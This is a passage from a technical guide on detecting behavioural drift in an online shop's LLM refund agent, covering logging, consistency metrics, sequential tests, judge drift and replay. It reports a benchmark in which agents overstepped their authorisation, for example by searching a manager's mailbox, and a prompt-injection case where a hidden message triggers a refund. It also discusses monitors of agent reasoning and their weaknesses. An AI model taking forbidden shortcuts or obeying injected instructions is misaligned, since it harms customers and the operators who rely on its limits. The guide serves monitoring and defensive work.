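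Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their cheap test to trigger a more thorough one. After an alarm, the shop could rerun 200 saved requests that represent its normal work and compare the success rate with the old 90%. If the runs are independent, 200 on each side of the comparison can reliably detect a fall to 80%, but a fall to 87% would usually be hard to distinguish from chance variation, even though it would mean 60 more failures a day.

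## What has to be measured when the system is an agent that uses tools?

A one-token probe can reveal that a provider has changed its model, but not whether the shop's agent still looks up an order before refunding it. To find that out, the shop has to record what the agent does on each request and compare whole trajectories, along with their cost and results.

### What to log for each run

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes logging rules for banks that use agents. For each run, the bank must log the agent's identifier, the time, a hash of the input, the written reasoning, the actions, the tools used and their results, and the output. (A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing a single character of the text gives a different code.) The identifier points to an inventory with the model version, the list of tools and a hash of the system prompt. The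 rules don't include cost or a judge's verdict, so the shop would have to add both.

| Logged for each run | What the shop can then detect |
|---|---|
| Version and hash of the system prompt, template, examples and sampling settings | An unannounced edit, or a drop in success that starts with an edit |
| Model name and version, as the API reports them | A new model, if the provider discloses it |
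| Versions of the tool descriptions and, separately, of the tool programs | A renamed parameter, or a refund program that begins to reject "39 euros" |
| Judge's model and scoring prompt | A fall in the success rate that starts with a new judge |
| Trajectory, with the arguments and result of every tool call | Refunds before lookups, wrong amounts, missing delivery dates |
| Tokens, time, number of calls and money | An agent that takes twice as many steps to the same result |
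| Outcome type and the judge's verdict | More escalations, or more failures |

Narayanan and Nagaraj also want a program to compare the hash of the running prompt with the registered hash before each high-risk run, and to suspend the agent if they differ. A template that inserts today's date would produce a new hash each day and fail this check. Hashing the template before the software fills in the date would avoid the problem.

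A good log also lets engineers repeat a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says engineers must control, replay or at least log the random parts of a run, and that current testing tools offer little help with this. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that records a run at each point where chance or outside data can enter, such as model answers and tool results. It can later replay some of the recorded results while new code produces the rest. If a refund went wrong last Tuesday, the shop could replay Tuesday's order lookup and run only the refund step with a corrected program. This stops working once the new run makes a call that the old one never made, because the record contains no result for it.

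Recording added 23 microseconds at each of these points, which is negligible next to a model call. However, Chawla and Koul tested only six recorded failures, with simulated model calls, and their figure doesn't cover storing or reading the logs.

### The cost and privacy limits of logging

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for a company like a bank. For the shop, storage is cheap. If an average trajectory has 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes, 2,000 requests a day produce 29 gigabytes a year. Reading the logs costs more. At $2 per million tokens, a judge that reads every trajectory costs $40 a day.

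Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more monitoring where the risk is higher. They cite network security, where operators may log one data packet in 1,000. At that rate, the shop would keep two trajectories a day. It would do better to store the short fields (versions, tool names, amounts, outcome, cost) for every run, and to closely review a random sample and all large refunds.

Full trajectories also contain names, addresses and complaints. Srikumar and Nguyen want the log format to specify what gets logged, who can read it and how long it is kept. Narayanan and Nagaraj want banks to keep their records, typically for seven years, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Such a log makes it hard to delete one customer's data on request. The shop could keep the short fields for years and delete the texts after a few weeks, but then it couldn't replay the deleted runs or score them with a new judge.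 It can keep probe runs in full because their customers are invented.

### Four consistency scores

Rabanser and colleagues run every task several times and calculate four scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the runs were all alike. Suppose the shop runs the kettle request three times:

| Run | Actions | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up, refund, reply | Yes | 4 cents |
| 2 | Look up, refund, reply | Yes | 4 cents |
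| 3 | Look up, escalate, reply | No | 7 cents |

*Outcome consistency* measures whether runs of the same task succeed or fail together. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks,

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

Two successes in three runs give a score of $1 - 4 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 = 0.11$. A task scores 1 if every run fails, because the agent is consistent.

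The score depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but random variation alone raises its average score to 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. The shop should compare only scores from the same number of runs.

*Trajectory consistency by action frequency* compares how often each action occurs. A program turns run $i$ of task $t$ into a list of shares $\mathbf{p}_t^{(i)}$ (here a third each for lookup, refund and reply) and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence for every pair among the $K$ runs:

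$$C_{\text{freq}} = 1 - \frac{2}{T K (K-1)} \sum_t \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}\big(\mathbf{p}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{p}_t^{(j)}\big).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 between runs 1 and 2 and 1/3 between run 3 and each of the others. The average is 0.22 and the score is 0.78.

*Trajectory consistency by action order* uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives $\hat d$:

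$$C_{\text{order}} = 1 - \frac{2}{T K (K-1)} \sum_t \sum_{i<j} \hat d_t^{(i,j)}.$$

One replacement in three actions gives 1/3, so this score is also 0.78.

*Resource consistency* divides the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of each resource $r$, such as money or time, by its mean $\mu_r$ and averages the results over all $|R|$ resources:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\Big).$$

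The three costs have a mean of 5 cents and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the score is $e^{-0.28} = 0.75$.

### Equal success, different trajectories

Suppose two agents each handle the kettle request three times. Agent A always looks up the order, issues the refund and replies. Agent B does the same in its first two runs, but in its third it takes the price from the customer's message, refunds 39 euros and only then looks up the order. The customer had named the right price, so all six runs end with a correct refund.

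| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency by action frequency | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency by action order | 1 | 0.56 |

Agent B may one day refund whatever amount a customer claims to have paid, and only the order score gives a hint of this.

Outcome consistency can also differ between agents with the same success rate. An agent that always fails on the same 10% of tasks scores 1, while one that fails on every task 10% of the time has a true score of 0.64. The second agent's customers can try again after a failure, but the first agent's failures are easier to find and fix.

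Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are more consistent in which actions they choose than in the order they take them. Raj, Krishna and colleagues report the same pattern in *Consistency as a Testable Property* (2026) when they change the task's surroundings. In one test, they moved the description of a software bug from the prompt into an issue tracker, which the agent had to query. An agent built on Kimi-K2 then solved only 25% of the tasks. Its consistency was 0.931 for the frequency of its actions and 0.549 for their order.

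The order score tends to be lower than the frequency score even for a stable agent, because any change in the frequencies also changes the sequence, and the sequence can change while the frequencies stay the same. The shop should therefore compare each score with its own value from the accepted period.

Both scores also ignore the arguments of a tool call. If the agent starts to refund 45 euros instead of 39, the sequence of actions stays the same. Raj and colleagues found runs that called the same tool and differed only in whether they filled in an optional parameter. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares matched calls and calculates the share of important parameters that changed in a harmful direction. If two of the three important parameters in a refund call get worse, the score is 2/3. A change in the safe direction counts as no change.

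*DriftGuard* (2026) looks for changes in the choice of tool, its arguments and the structure of the calls. It measures effects on security and on the result separately, because a changed action may make no difference to either.

### Outcome types in two versions

A simpler comparison uses $D$ from *RADE*, the share of fixed requests on which two versions choose a different type of outcome, minus the baseline disagreement between runs of the same version. Let $p_a$ and $q_a$ be the old and new probabilities of outcome type $a$ on one request. The excess disagreement is

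$$D_{\text{old,new}} - \tfrac12\big(D_{\text{old,old}} + D_{\text{new,new}}\big) = \tfrac12\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2.$$

Suppose the old version refunds the kettle in 80% of runs and the new one in 60%, and both escalate otherwise. An old run and a new run disagree 44% of the time. Two old runs disagree 32% of the time and two new runs 48%, so the baseline is their average, 40%, and the excess is only 4 points. Most of the raw disagreement is noise, but refunds have still fallen by 20 points. Even a small excess is worth investigating, because the formula squares the differences.

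The shop needs at least two runs of each version per request to estimate the baseline. It should also count the changes in each direction. If 40 requests move from refund to escalation and 38 move the other way, chance is a good explanation, but not if only five move the other way.

*RADE* recommends testing each update on two sets of requests, one reused for every update and one new. The reused set makes versions comparable, and the new set shows whether the old requests still represent what customers want.

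### Building a paraphrase panel

A probe set with one wording per task can miss a change that affects only some phrasings. A *paraphrase panel* is a probe set in which each task appears in several equivalent wordings. The shop could build one in four steps:

1. Choose 40 tasks with known correct results. Most should follow the mix of live traffic, and a few should cover rare but expensive cases, such as a late delivery of a final-sale item.
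2. Write five wordings of each task, some in the style of real customers with typing errors and fragments.
3. Have two people who haven't seen the original write down the correct result for each wording and every condition that matters, such as dates and amounts. Discard any wording on which they disagree.
4. Run each wording five times, or 1,000 runs in total, on a copy of the order database that a program resets before each run.

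If a second model plays the customer in longer conversations, the shop has to log that model's version too, because a change in it would look like a change in the agent.

The third step is the hardest. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may subtly change what a task requires, and that this is still difficult to check. When they paraphrased bug reports 3, 6 and 10 times in a row, success fell gradually. They consider the meaning intact in all three cases, but ten rewrites could easily lose a detail, so altered tasks may explain part of the fall.

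### Tasks, wordings and repeats

The results vary for three reasons: some tasks are harder, some wordings work less well, and the same prompt can give different results. Let $p_{tw}$ be the probability of success on task $t$ in wording $w$, and $\bar p$ the overall success rate. The total variance of a single run then splits into

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}.$$

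The first part is the variance of the tasks' average success rates, the second is the average variance between wordings of the same task, and the third is the average of $p_{tw}(1-p_{tw})$. With only five runs per wording, the observed success rates would differ between wordings even if wording had no effect. The shop therefore has to subtract $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/5$ from the observed variance between wordings and make a similar correction for tasks.

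Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time, so the total is 0.09, and the parts are 0.030 for tasks, 0.015 for wordings and 0.045 for repeats. With $T$ tasks, $W$ wordings and $K$ repeats, the variance of the panel's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{TW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{TWK}.$$

With 40 tasks, five wordings and five repeats, the standard error is 2.9 points. Doubling the repeats hardly changes it, while doubling the tasks reduces it to 2.1.

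Those figures apply if the shop uses the panel to estimate success on requests in general. If it runs the same panel in March and June, the tasks and wordings are identical, so only variation between repeated runs adds noise. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.95 points, and the panel can reliably detect a change of about 2.7 points, but only for these 40 tasks.

### The average, the worst wording and the spread

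Suppose that in March the agent succeeds on the kettle request 90% of the time with each of the five wordings. In June, it always succeeds with four of them but only half the time with the fifth. The average is still 90%, so if the shop tracked only the average, it would miss the decline for customers who use the fifth wording. If it tracked only the worst wording, it would miss a fall in the other four.

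The lowest observed success rate tends to underestimate the worst wording's true rate, because a wording can score lowest partly through bad luck. If five wordings each have a true success rate of 90% and each is run five times, the lowest observed rate averages 74%. The shop can avoid this bias by choosing the worst wording from one set of runs and estimating its success rate from another. It can also track each wording separately from month to month.

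A widening spread is a warning even if the average stays the same, because success then depends more on how customers write. If the share of customers who use the fifth wording rises from 20% to 40%, success on the kettle request falls from 90% to 80% in June. The same shift would not have changed the success rate in March. A wider spread can also mean that more requests have become near-ties, so the next small edit to the prompt could flip more of them.

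But the spread may not give *early* warning. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) followed GPT-4o-mini through 30 dialogues of 100 turns. A consistency score fell slowly from 0.79 to 0.64, long after the model had lost most of its accuracy, and the score rose between turns 6 and 15. The study's drift tests failed all three evaluations, partly because accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, before a detector had a reference period. This was a small 2024 model losing accuracy within a conversation, so the result may not apply to changes over weeks. The finding is still a good reason to check an agent's results directly, since an agent can be consistently wrong.

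### How many runs a comparison needs

To detect a fall from $p_1 = 90\%$ to $p_2 = 85\%$ with 80% power at the 5% level, the shop needs this many independent runs in each period:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.2175}{0.0025} \approx 680.$$

Independent means that each run uses a different request. If the runs come in groups of $m$ repeats of the same task, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the number grows by a factor of

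$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the shop needs about 2,050 runs per period, on 410 tasks. Five repeats of one task then contain as much information as 1.7 independent runs.

This factor applies if the two periods use different tasks. If both periods use the same tasks, the correlation helps because differences between tasks cancel out. About 340 runs per period are enough to show that success on those particular tasks has fallen.

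*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a smaller number, about 100 runs per scenario, for detecting a larger drop of 10 points with 90% power. That number fits a one-sided test against a known success rate of 90%. If the shop also has to estimate the old rate from runs, it needs about 210 runs in each period.

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. His own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At these rates, the shop's 2,050 runs could cost from about $60 to $31,000, so the shop should measure the cost of a typical run before choosing the size of its panel.

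He also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to "pass" and "fail". That would be the right verdict on the earlier fall to 87% in 200 saved requests.

### Agent drift monitors proposed in 2026

Several monitors from 2026 combine such measurements into one alarm, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures of answers, tool use, coordination between agents and unusual behaviour. The index raises an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Across 847 simulated workflows, drifting systems succeeded on 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures reflect the simulation's assumptions, since no real agents were measured.

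The average can also hide a serious fault. Each of the three measures of tool use has a weight of about 0.083. If the choice of tools changed completely and nothing else did, the index would fall from its simulated starting value of 0.94 to 0.86, still well above the alarm limit. A quarter of the weight is for coordination between agents, but the shop has only one agent.

Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor the agent's written reasoning. Their system embeds the reasoning from at least 500 approved runs of a high-risk agent and averages the vectors into a "Golden Path". It then measures the angle between this average and that of the latest 100 live runs. In their test, the monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten unaltered ones. However, the test used synthetic vectors and no language model, and the artificial drift was large.

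The threshold has to be set using samples of the same sizes as in live use. In the test, Narayanan and Nagaraj set it by comparing two halves of the approved runs, and unaltered high-risk agents exceeded it about 90% of the time, because an average of 100 live runs is noisier than an average of 250. An average also can't detect a widening spread if half the runs move one way and half the other. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

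*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a company's monitor for coding agents. It compares each user prompt with example sentences that describe good and bad working habits. Its AUC was 0.92 on 100 synthetic prompts and 0.83 on real-session prompts labelled by a language model. But like any input monitor, it doesn't measure what the agent does. The monitor is itself sensitive to wording. Rewriting the example sentences from general maxims into concrete actions raised the AUC on the synthetic prompts from 0.51 to 0.79.

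Bhardwaj tested his methods on five models in three scenarios, one of them customer support. His monitor condenses each trajectory into a short vector, or fingerprint, and compares the average fingerprints of two agent versions using Hotelling's $T^2$ test, which extends the t-test to several measures at once. This detected 86% of changes, while comparing pass rates detected none. The result is good evidence that trajectories contain information that a pass rate leaves out, but it doesn't show that fingerprints are better at detecting *harmful* changes, because an agent can change how it does a task without failing more often. Bhardwaj also claims cost savings of up to 100% from analysing stored trajectories, but stored trajectories show only how the old version acted.

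Raj and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy to compare trajectories. For each task, they collect several runs under the original conditions and several under altered ones, calculate the discrepancy between the two sets, and average it over the tasks. The shop could instead compare runs from March with runs from June.

| Monitor | What it compares | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rath | 12 measures of answers, tools and coordination | Simulated workflows only |
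| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Embeddings of written reasoning | Synthetic vectors only |
| Wang | User prompts and example sentences | Synthetic prompts, and real sessions with labels from a model |
| Bhardwaj | Fingerprints of trajectories | 7,605 runs on five models |
| Raj and colleagues | Frequency and order of actions | Real runs of two agents on three benchmarks, with altered prompts and environments |

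For the shop, per-task comparisons of trajectories have better support than a single stability index, and they are easier to investigate after an alarm.

### Actions outside the agent's authority

An agent can also overstep its authority within a single run. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. A program checked every tool call and its arguments against a list of forbidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks, but 57% of its runs contained at least one forbidden action, and only 40% completed the task without one.

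These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the tasks were built to tempt them. When people checked 20 tasks, they found a workable permitted route in only 70%. Across the benchmark, though, 86% of the analysed tasks had at least one run that succeeded without a forbidden action, so most of the departures were probably avoidable.

The shop should count such actions separately from failures, because an agent can open another customer's order history and still end the run with a correct refund. As with other faults within a run, only a change in their rate between two periods is behavioural drift, and that change may not affect the success rate.

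## Which part changed, and can the scores be trusted?

Suppose the agent's measured success rate falls from 90% to 80%. Before editing the agent, the shop should check whether chance could explain the drop and whether the judge still scores as it did. If the drop is real, the shop can rerun old requests to find which part of the system caused it.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the shop decides in advance how many runs to collect and tests once. As with the daily input tests described earlier, each extra test is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. If the shop tests all the data so far at 20 evenly spaced moments, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. With enough tests, it approaches 100%.

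An *e-process* avoids this by measuring evidence as money in a betting game. The bettor starts with 1 euro and bets that the agent has become worse. As long as the agent is fine, the game is fair or unfavourable to the bettor, so a large fortune is evidence that something has changed.

To test a success rate of at least 90% against a rate of 80%, the shop multiplies the evidence after each run by the ratio of the two probabilities of what happened:

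$$\text{failure: } \frac{0.20}{0.10} = 2, \qquad \text{success: } \frac{0.80}{0.90} = \frac{8}{9}.$$

If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is $0.9 \times \tfrac89 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1$. If it is higher, the average is below 1. The expected evidence therefore never exceeds 1, whenever the shop decides to stop, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) derives from the optional stopping theorem. *Ville's inequality* turns this into a limit on false alarms. For evidence $E_t$ after $t$ runs,

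$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) points out that the 5% limit on the probability of a false alarm holds for any stopping rule, including stopping as soon as that happens.

| Runs | Failures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 70 | 14 | 22 |
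| 5 | 5 | 32 |

If the true rate is 80%, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by $0.2 \ln 2 + 0.8 \ln \tfrac89 = 0.044$ per run. Reaching 20 takes about $\ln 20 / 0.044 \approx 67$ runs, or roughly 70 because the last step usually overshoots. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses the same approximation, which divides the logarithm of the threshold by the growth rate.

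This bet suits a fall to 80%. It would need more than 800 runs to detect a fall to 85%, and if the true rate is above about 85.5%, the evidence tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off. A bet designed for a fall to 85% multiplies the evidence by 1.5 after a failure and by 17/18 after a success, and detects that fall in about 250 runs.

The estimate of 70 runs also assumes that the agent gets worse just as the game begins. If the agent is healthy for the first 1,000 runs, the evidence shrinks so much that the alarm would take about 900 runs to go off after the agent gets worse. The shop could instead start a new game every morning, as in the scheme by Podkopaev and Ramdas described earlier, and raise the threshold to 365 to keep false alarms to about one a year. Detecting a fall to 80% at the start of the day would then take about 130 runs, or an hour and a half of traffic.

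A threshold of $1/\alpha$ is often stricter than necessary. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), the shop can use a lower threshold if it commits to a maximum number of runs, but the guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that number.

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) apply an e-process to whole distributions of behaviour. Their test sends each prompt to an old and a new model and scores both answers, and a small neural network trained on earlier answers places the bets. The operator can set a tolerance so that small changes don't count. In one experiment, they fine-tuned three open models to remove safety training. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected even the mildest versions in almost 80% of trials within 2,000 answers, while false alarms stayed below 5% for all three models.

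### What dependence does to the guarantee

The guarantee requires that, if the agent is fine, the next multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 whatever has happened so far, so the runs don't have to be independent. In the shop's test, this means that the next run of a fine agent must have at least a 90% chance of success given all the earlier results.

Suppose the shop runs each task five times and the five results always agree. A failed task then multiplies the evidence by $2^5 = 32$, which is enough for an alarm. An agent with a 90% success rate fails the first task 10% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is twice the 5% limit after one task. The shop can fix this by averaging the five multipliers and using the average once per task. This works because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however strongly the runs are correlated.

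Live traffic is harder to fix. Xie describes deployed language models as dependent processes in which users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. If the order database fails for ten minutes, a dozen requests may fail together and set off the alarm, even if the long-run success rate is still 90%. A monitor that draws tasks at random from a fixed probe set avoids changes in customers' behaviour, but a database failure would still affect it.

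### When the judge changes

An e-process counts whatever the judge labels a failure. Richter and colleagues score both models' answers with the same scorer, so a change in the scorer affects both sides of the comparison. But when a dashboard compares today's scores with those from March, a change in the scorer since then affects only today's scores.

In the earlier example from *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, new versions of ChatGPT's judge prompt changed the mean score of the same eight Gemini outputs from 0 to 8 and then to 10. The scores alone don't show which version was right, so a person has to score the outputs too. The study recommends keeping the judge's version fixed and never averaging scores from different versions, because an average of 0, 8 and 10 would not be a meaningful measure of the outputs.

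A new judge model can have a similar effect when the judge prompt stays the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how well text passages answer search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks directly for a grade from 0 to 3. The other, EXAM, has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions and derives the grade from those ratings. On the 2019 data, the share of exact matches with the human grades was:

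| Prompt | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| EXAM | 39.0% | 45.1% |

The newer model was a much worse judge with one prompt and a better one with the other. Better overall agreement can also hide new errors. With the UMBRELA prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1, but Yu and colleagues found that 5.7% of cases went from right to wrong. If the shop updates its judge, it should compare the old and new verdicts case by case.

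### How "Who Drifted" separates the judge from the agent

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a monitor that runs two e-processes side by side, one tracking the live scores and the other tracking the judge.

A cheap judge scores every live output from 0 to 1, and a strong judge scores a random sample of them (30% in the main experiments). The strong judge's scores are used to correct the cheap judge's errors, as staff verdicts were in the earlier example of prediction-powered monitoring. The main e-process tests whether the average strong-judge score has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level.

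Li runs this test separately for each combination of topic and scoring criterion, and raises the alarm threshold to allow for the number of tests. In one experiment, quality fell on one criterion for one topic. When the drop was mild, a test that pooled all the topics never detected it. The shop should test refunds and order lookups separately.

The second e-process uses an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of outputs with human scores. After every fifth live output, the current strong judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. If $y$ is the judge's score and $h$ the human score, the rescaled gap is

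$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2},$$

which is 0.5 if they agree. Let $g_0$ be the average gap over all the anchors before monitoring begins. To test for a harsher judge, the monitor multiplies the evidence by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g),$$

where $\lambda$ is the stake, which depends only on earlier anchor scores. A second bet with the opposite sign tests for a more lenient judge.

Suppose the shop's judge used to agree with staff on average, so $g_0 = 0.5$, and now gives 0.6 to trajectories that staff scored 0.8. Each gap is then 0.4, and with a stake of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.1. With one scoring criterion and a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 20 (two bets divided by 0.1). The alarm comes after 32 anchors, or 160 live requests.

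The anchors never change, so a worse agent can't affect their scores. The monitor combines the two alarms as follows:

- If neither goes off, the verdict is "none".
- If only the main alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm follows more than $W$ live outputs later, the verdict is "system".
- In all other cases where the anchor alarm goes off, the verdict is "judge".

$W$ is a waiting period that gives the anchors time to show whether the judge has changed. It is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores, which may set off the main alarm first. With $W = 300$, the shop would wait about three and a half hours before concluding that the agent had changed.

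### The experiments

Li tested the monitor on 1,498 rated assistant answers and 1,498 rated summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and each condition used 60 streams. In the first test, an artificial shift lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With a waiting period of 50 items, the verdicts on the assistant answers were:

| What changed | Anchors | "None" | "System" | "Judge" |
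|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200, one every 5 items | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System | 200, one every 5 items | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge | 200, one every 5 items | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 200, one every 5 items | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Judge | 50, one every 20 items | 0 | 48 | 12 |

The last row shows that using too few anchors can cause a worse error than a missed detection. The main alarm went off long before the anchor alarm, and the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the system.

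Two other tests used real changes of judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores rose slightly on most criteria. The monitor detected this in all 60 streams of answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, partly because the main alarm responds only to falling scores. The replacement, which Li calls a silent version bump, was a switch to a smaller model, so an ordinary update might be harder to detect.

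A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the live scores. Across 120 streams of assistant answers in which the judge had changed, half of them with a system change too, the monitor wrongly blamed the system in 29 with a waiting period of 50 items and in 10 with a period of 300. For summaries, the errors fell from 5 to 0. (Li's abstract counts 240 correct verdicts there, but the results table covers 120 streams.)

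Li also ran a z-test on the same anchor scores, using a rolling window and a 5% level and repeating the test after each new score. He calls this the industry's default method. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged answer streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the e-process. Li cites no survey showing that the z-test is the default, but the result is a strong argument against using it this way. After calibration on 60 unchanged streams, a Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting a change in an average, raised false alarms in only 8% of the unchanged answer streams, but it also detected the lenient judge only 8% of the time.

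The full monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. For the shop, that would reduce the earlier estimate of $40 a day to about $26. A version at 21% of the full cost missed most of the system changes.

### What the anchors can't separate

If the judge and the agent both change, the verdict is "judge". Li chose this because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The shop then has to correct the judge before it can tell whether the agent has become worse too.

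The anchors also have to remain correct. If management cuts the refund window from 30 days to 14, a judge that applies the new policy will disagree with the old human scores, and the monitor will count the disagreement as the judge's error. Staff have to re-score the anchors after any such change. Pooling the anchors across topics makes it harder to detect a judge that has changed on only one topic, such as refund disputes.

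Li's experiments reuse stored judge scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live judge can vary between runs, so the starting average $g_0$ is only an estimate. If it is slightly wrong, the evidence can grow for months even though the judge hasn't changed. The shop can reduce this risk by scoring each anchor several times at the start and allowing a small tolerance.

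Even a correct "system" verdict doesn't identify the cause. It covers the requests, the configuration, the model and the environment.

### Replaying requests with one part swapped

To separate those causes, the shop can rerun logged requests with all the old parts, with all the new parts, and with one part swapped at a time, scoring every result with the same version of the judge. It can test the judge itself by re-scoring saved trajectories, which needs no new agent runs.

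Suppose the shop edited its system prompt in the week when the provider replaced the model, and success fell from 90% to 78%. A replay of the same requests gives:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 90% | 88% |
| New prompt | 89% | 78% |

The new prompt alone costs 1 point and the new model alone costs 2. If the effects simply added up, success with both would be 87%. It is 78%, so the remaining 9 of the 12 points are an *interaction*, a loss that occurs only when the two changes come together:

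$$78 - 89 - 88 + 90 = -9.$$

The new prompt might include the instruction "escalate if anything is unclear", which the old model applied to a few odd cases and the new model applies whenever a delivery date is missing.

If the shop swapped the parts one after the other, each part's share of the drop would depend on the order. If the prompt changed first, it would account for 1 point and the model for 11. If the model changed first, it would account for 2 points and the prompt for 10. The *Shapley value* averages each part's share over all the orders, which gives 5.5 points for the prompt and 6.5 for the model. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses this method to divide a change in performance among several shifts in the data. The shares add up to the full 12-point drop, but they can mislead someone who wants to fix the agent. Undoing the prompt edit alone would recover 10 points, not 5.5,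 and going back to the old model alone would recover 11, not 6.5.

Interactions also take many runs to measure, because the estimate combines the noise of four success rates. To detect a 9-point interaction with 80% power at the 5% level, the shop would need about 450 independent runs in each of the four cells, or 1,800 in total. Using the same requests in every cell usually reduces the number of runs needed.

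Five parts, each old or new, can be combined in 32 ways. A smaller plan tests 12 combinations: all parts old, all parts new, each part new with the rest old, and each part old with the rest new. If changing a part has a different effect when the rest are old than when they are new, that part interacts with at least one of the others.

Large interactions do occur. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the newer model lowered agreement by 20 points with one prompt and raised it by 6 with the other. Anthropic used a similar method on its coding agent in 2026, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. It says the new length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

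A rerun can miss the cause of a problem. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the product displayed reasoning made Anthropic's bug that deleted earlier reasoning hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find it. The shop's replay should therefore use exactly the same software its customers use.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Replay can also locate the mistake within one run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The refund call causes the harm, but the agent decided to make it one step earlier. The paper's tool restores the agent's state at a chosen step, lets the model choose again, continues the run many times, and compares how often the bad result occurs.

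A new choice at an early step also changes all the later ones, so even an irrelevant step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still makes a measurable difference. The method found the right step in small artificial examples where the cause was known, but this is only a first check.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control because an agent may recover by luck on a second try. They restore a simulated shop's back office to its exact earlier state, replace one of the agent's actions, and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action and subtract its success rate. Of 78 runs chosen because the agent failed their tasks repeatedly, they had to drop 16 because the agent succeeded in more than 20% of restarts with the original action.

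The shop needs the same control when it replays failures. Suppose it reruns 40 failed requests with the old prompt and 25 now succeed. If 18 also succeed in a rerun with the new prompt, the old prompt accounts for only 7 of the successes.

### Retired models and tools with side effects

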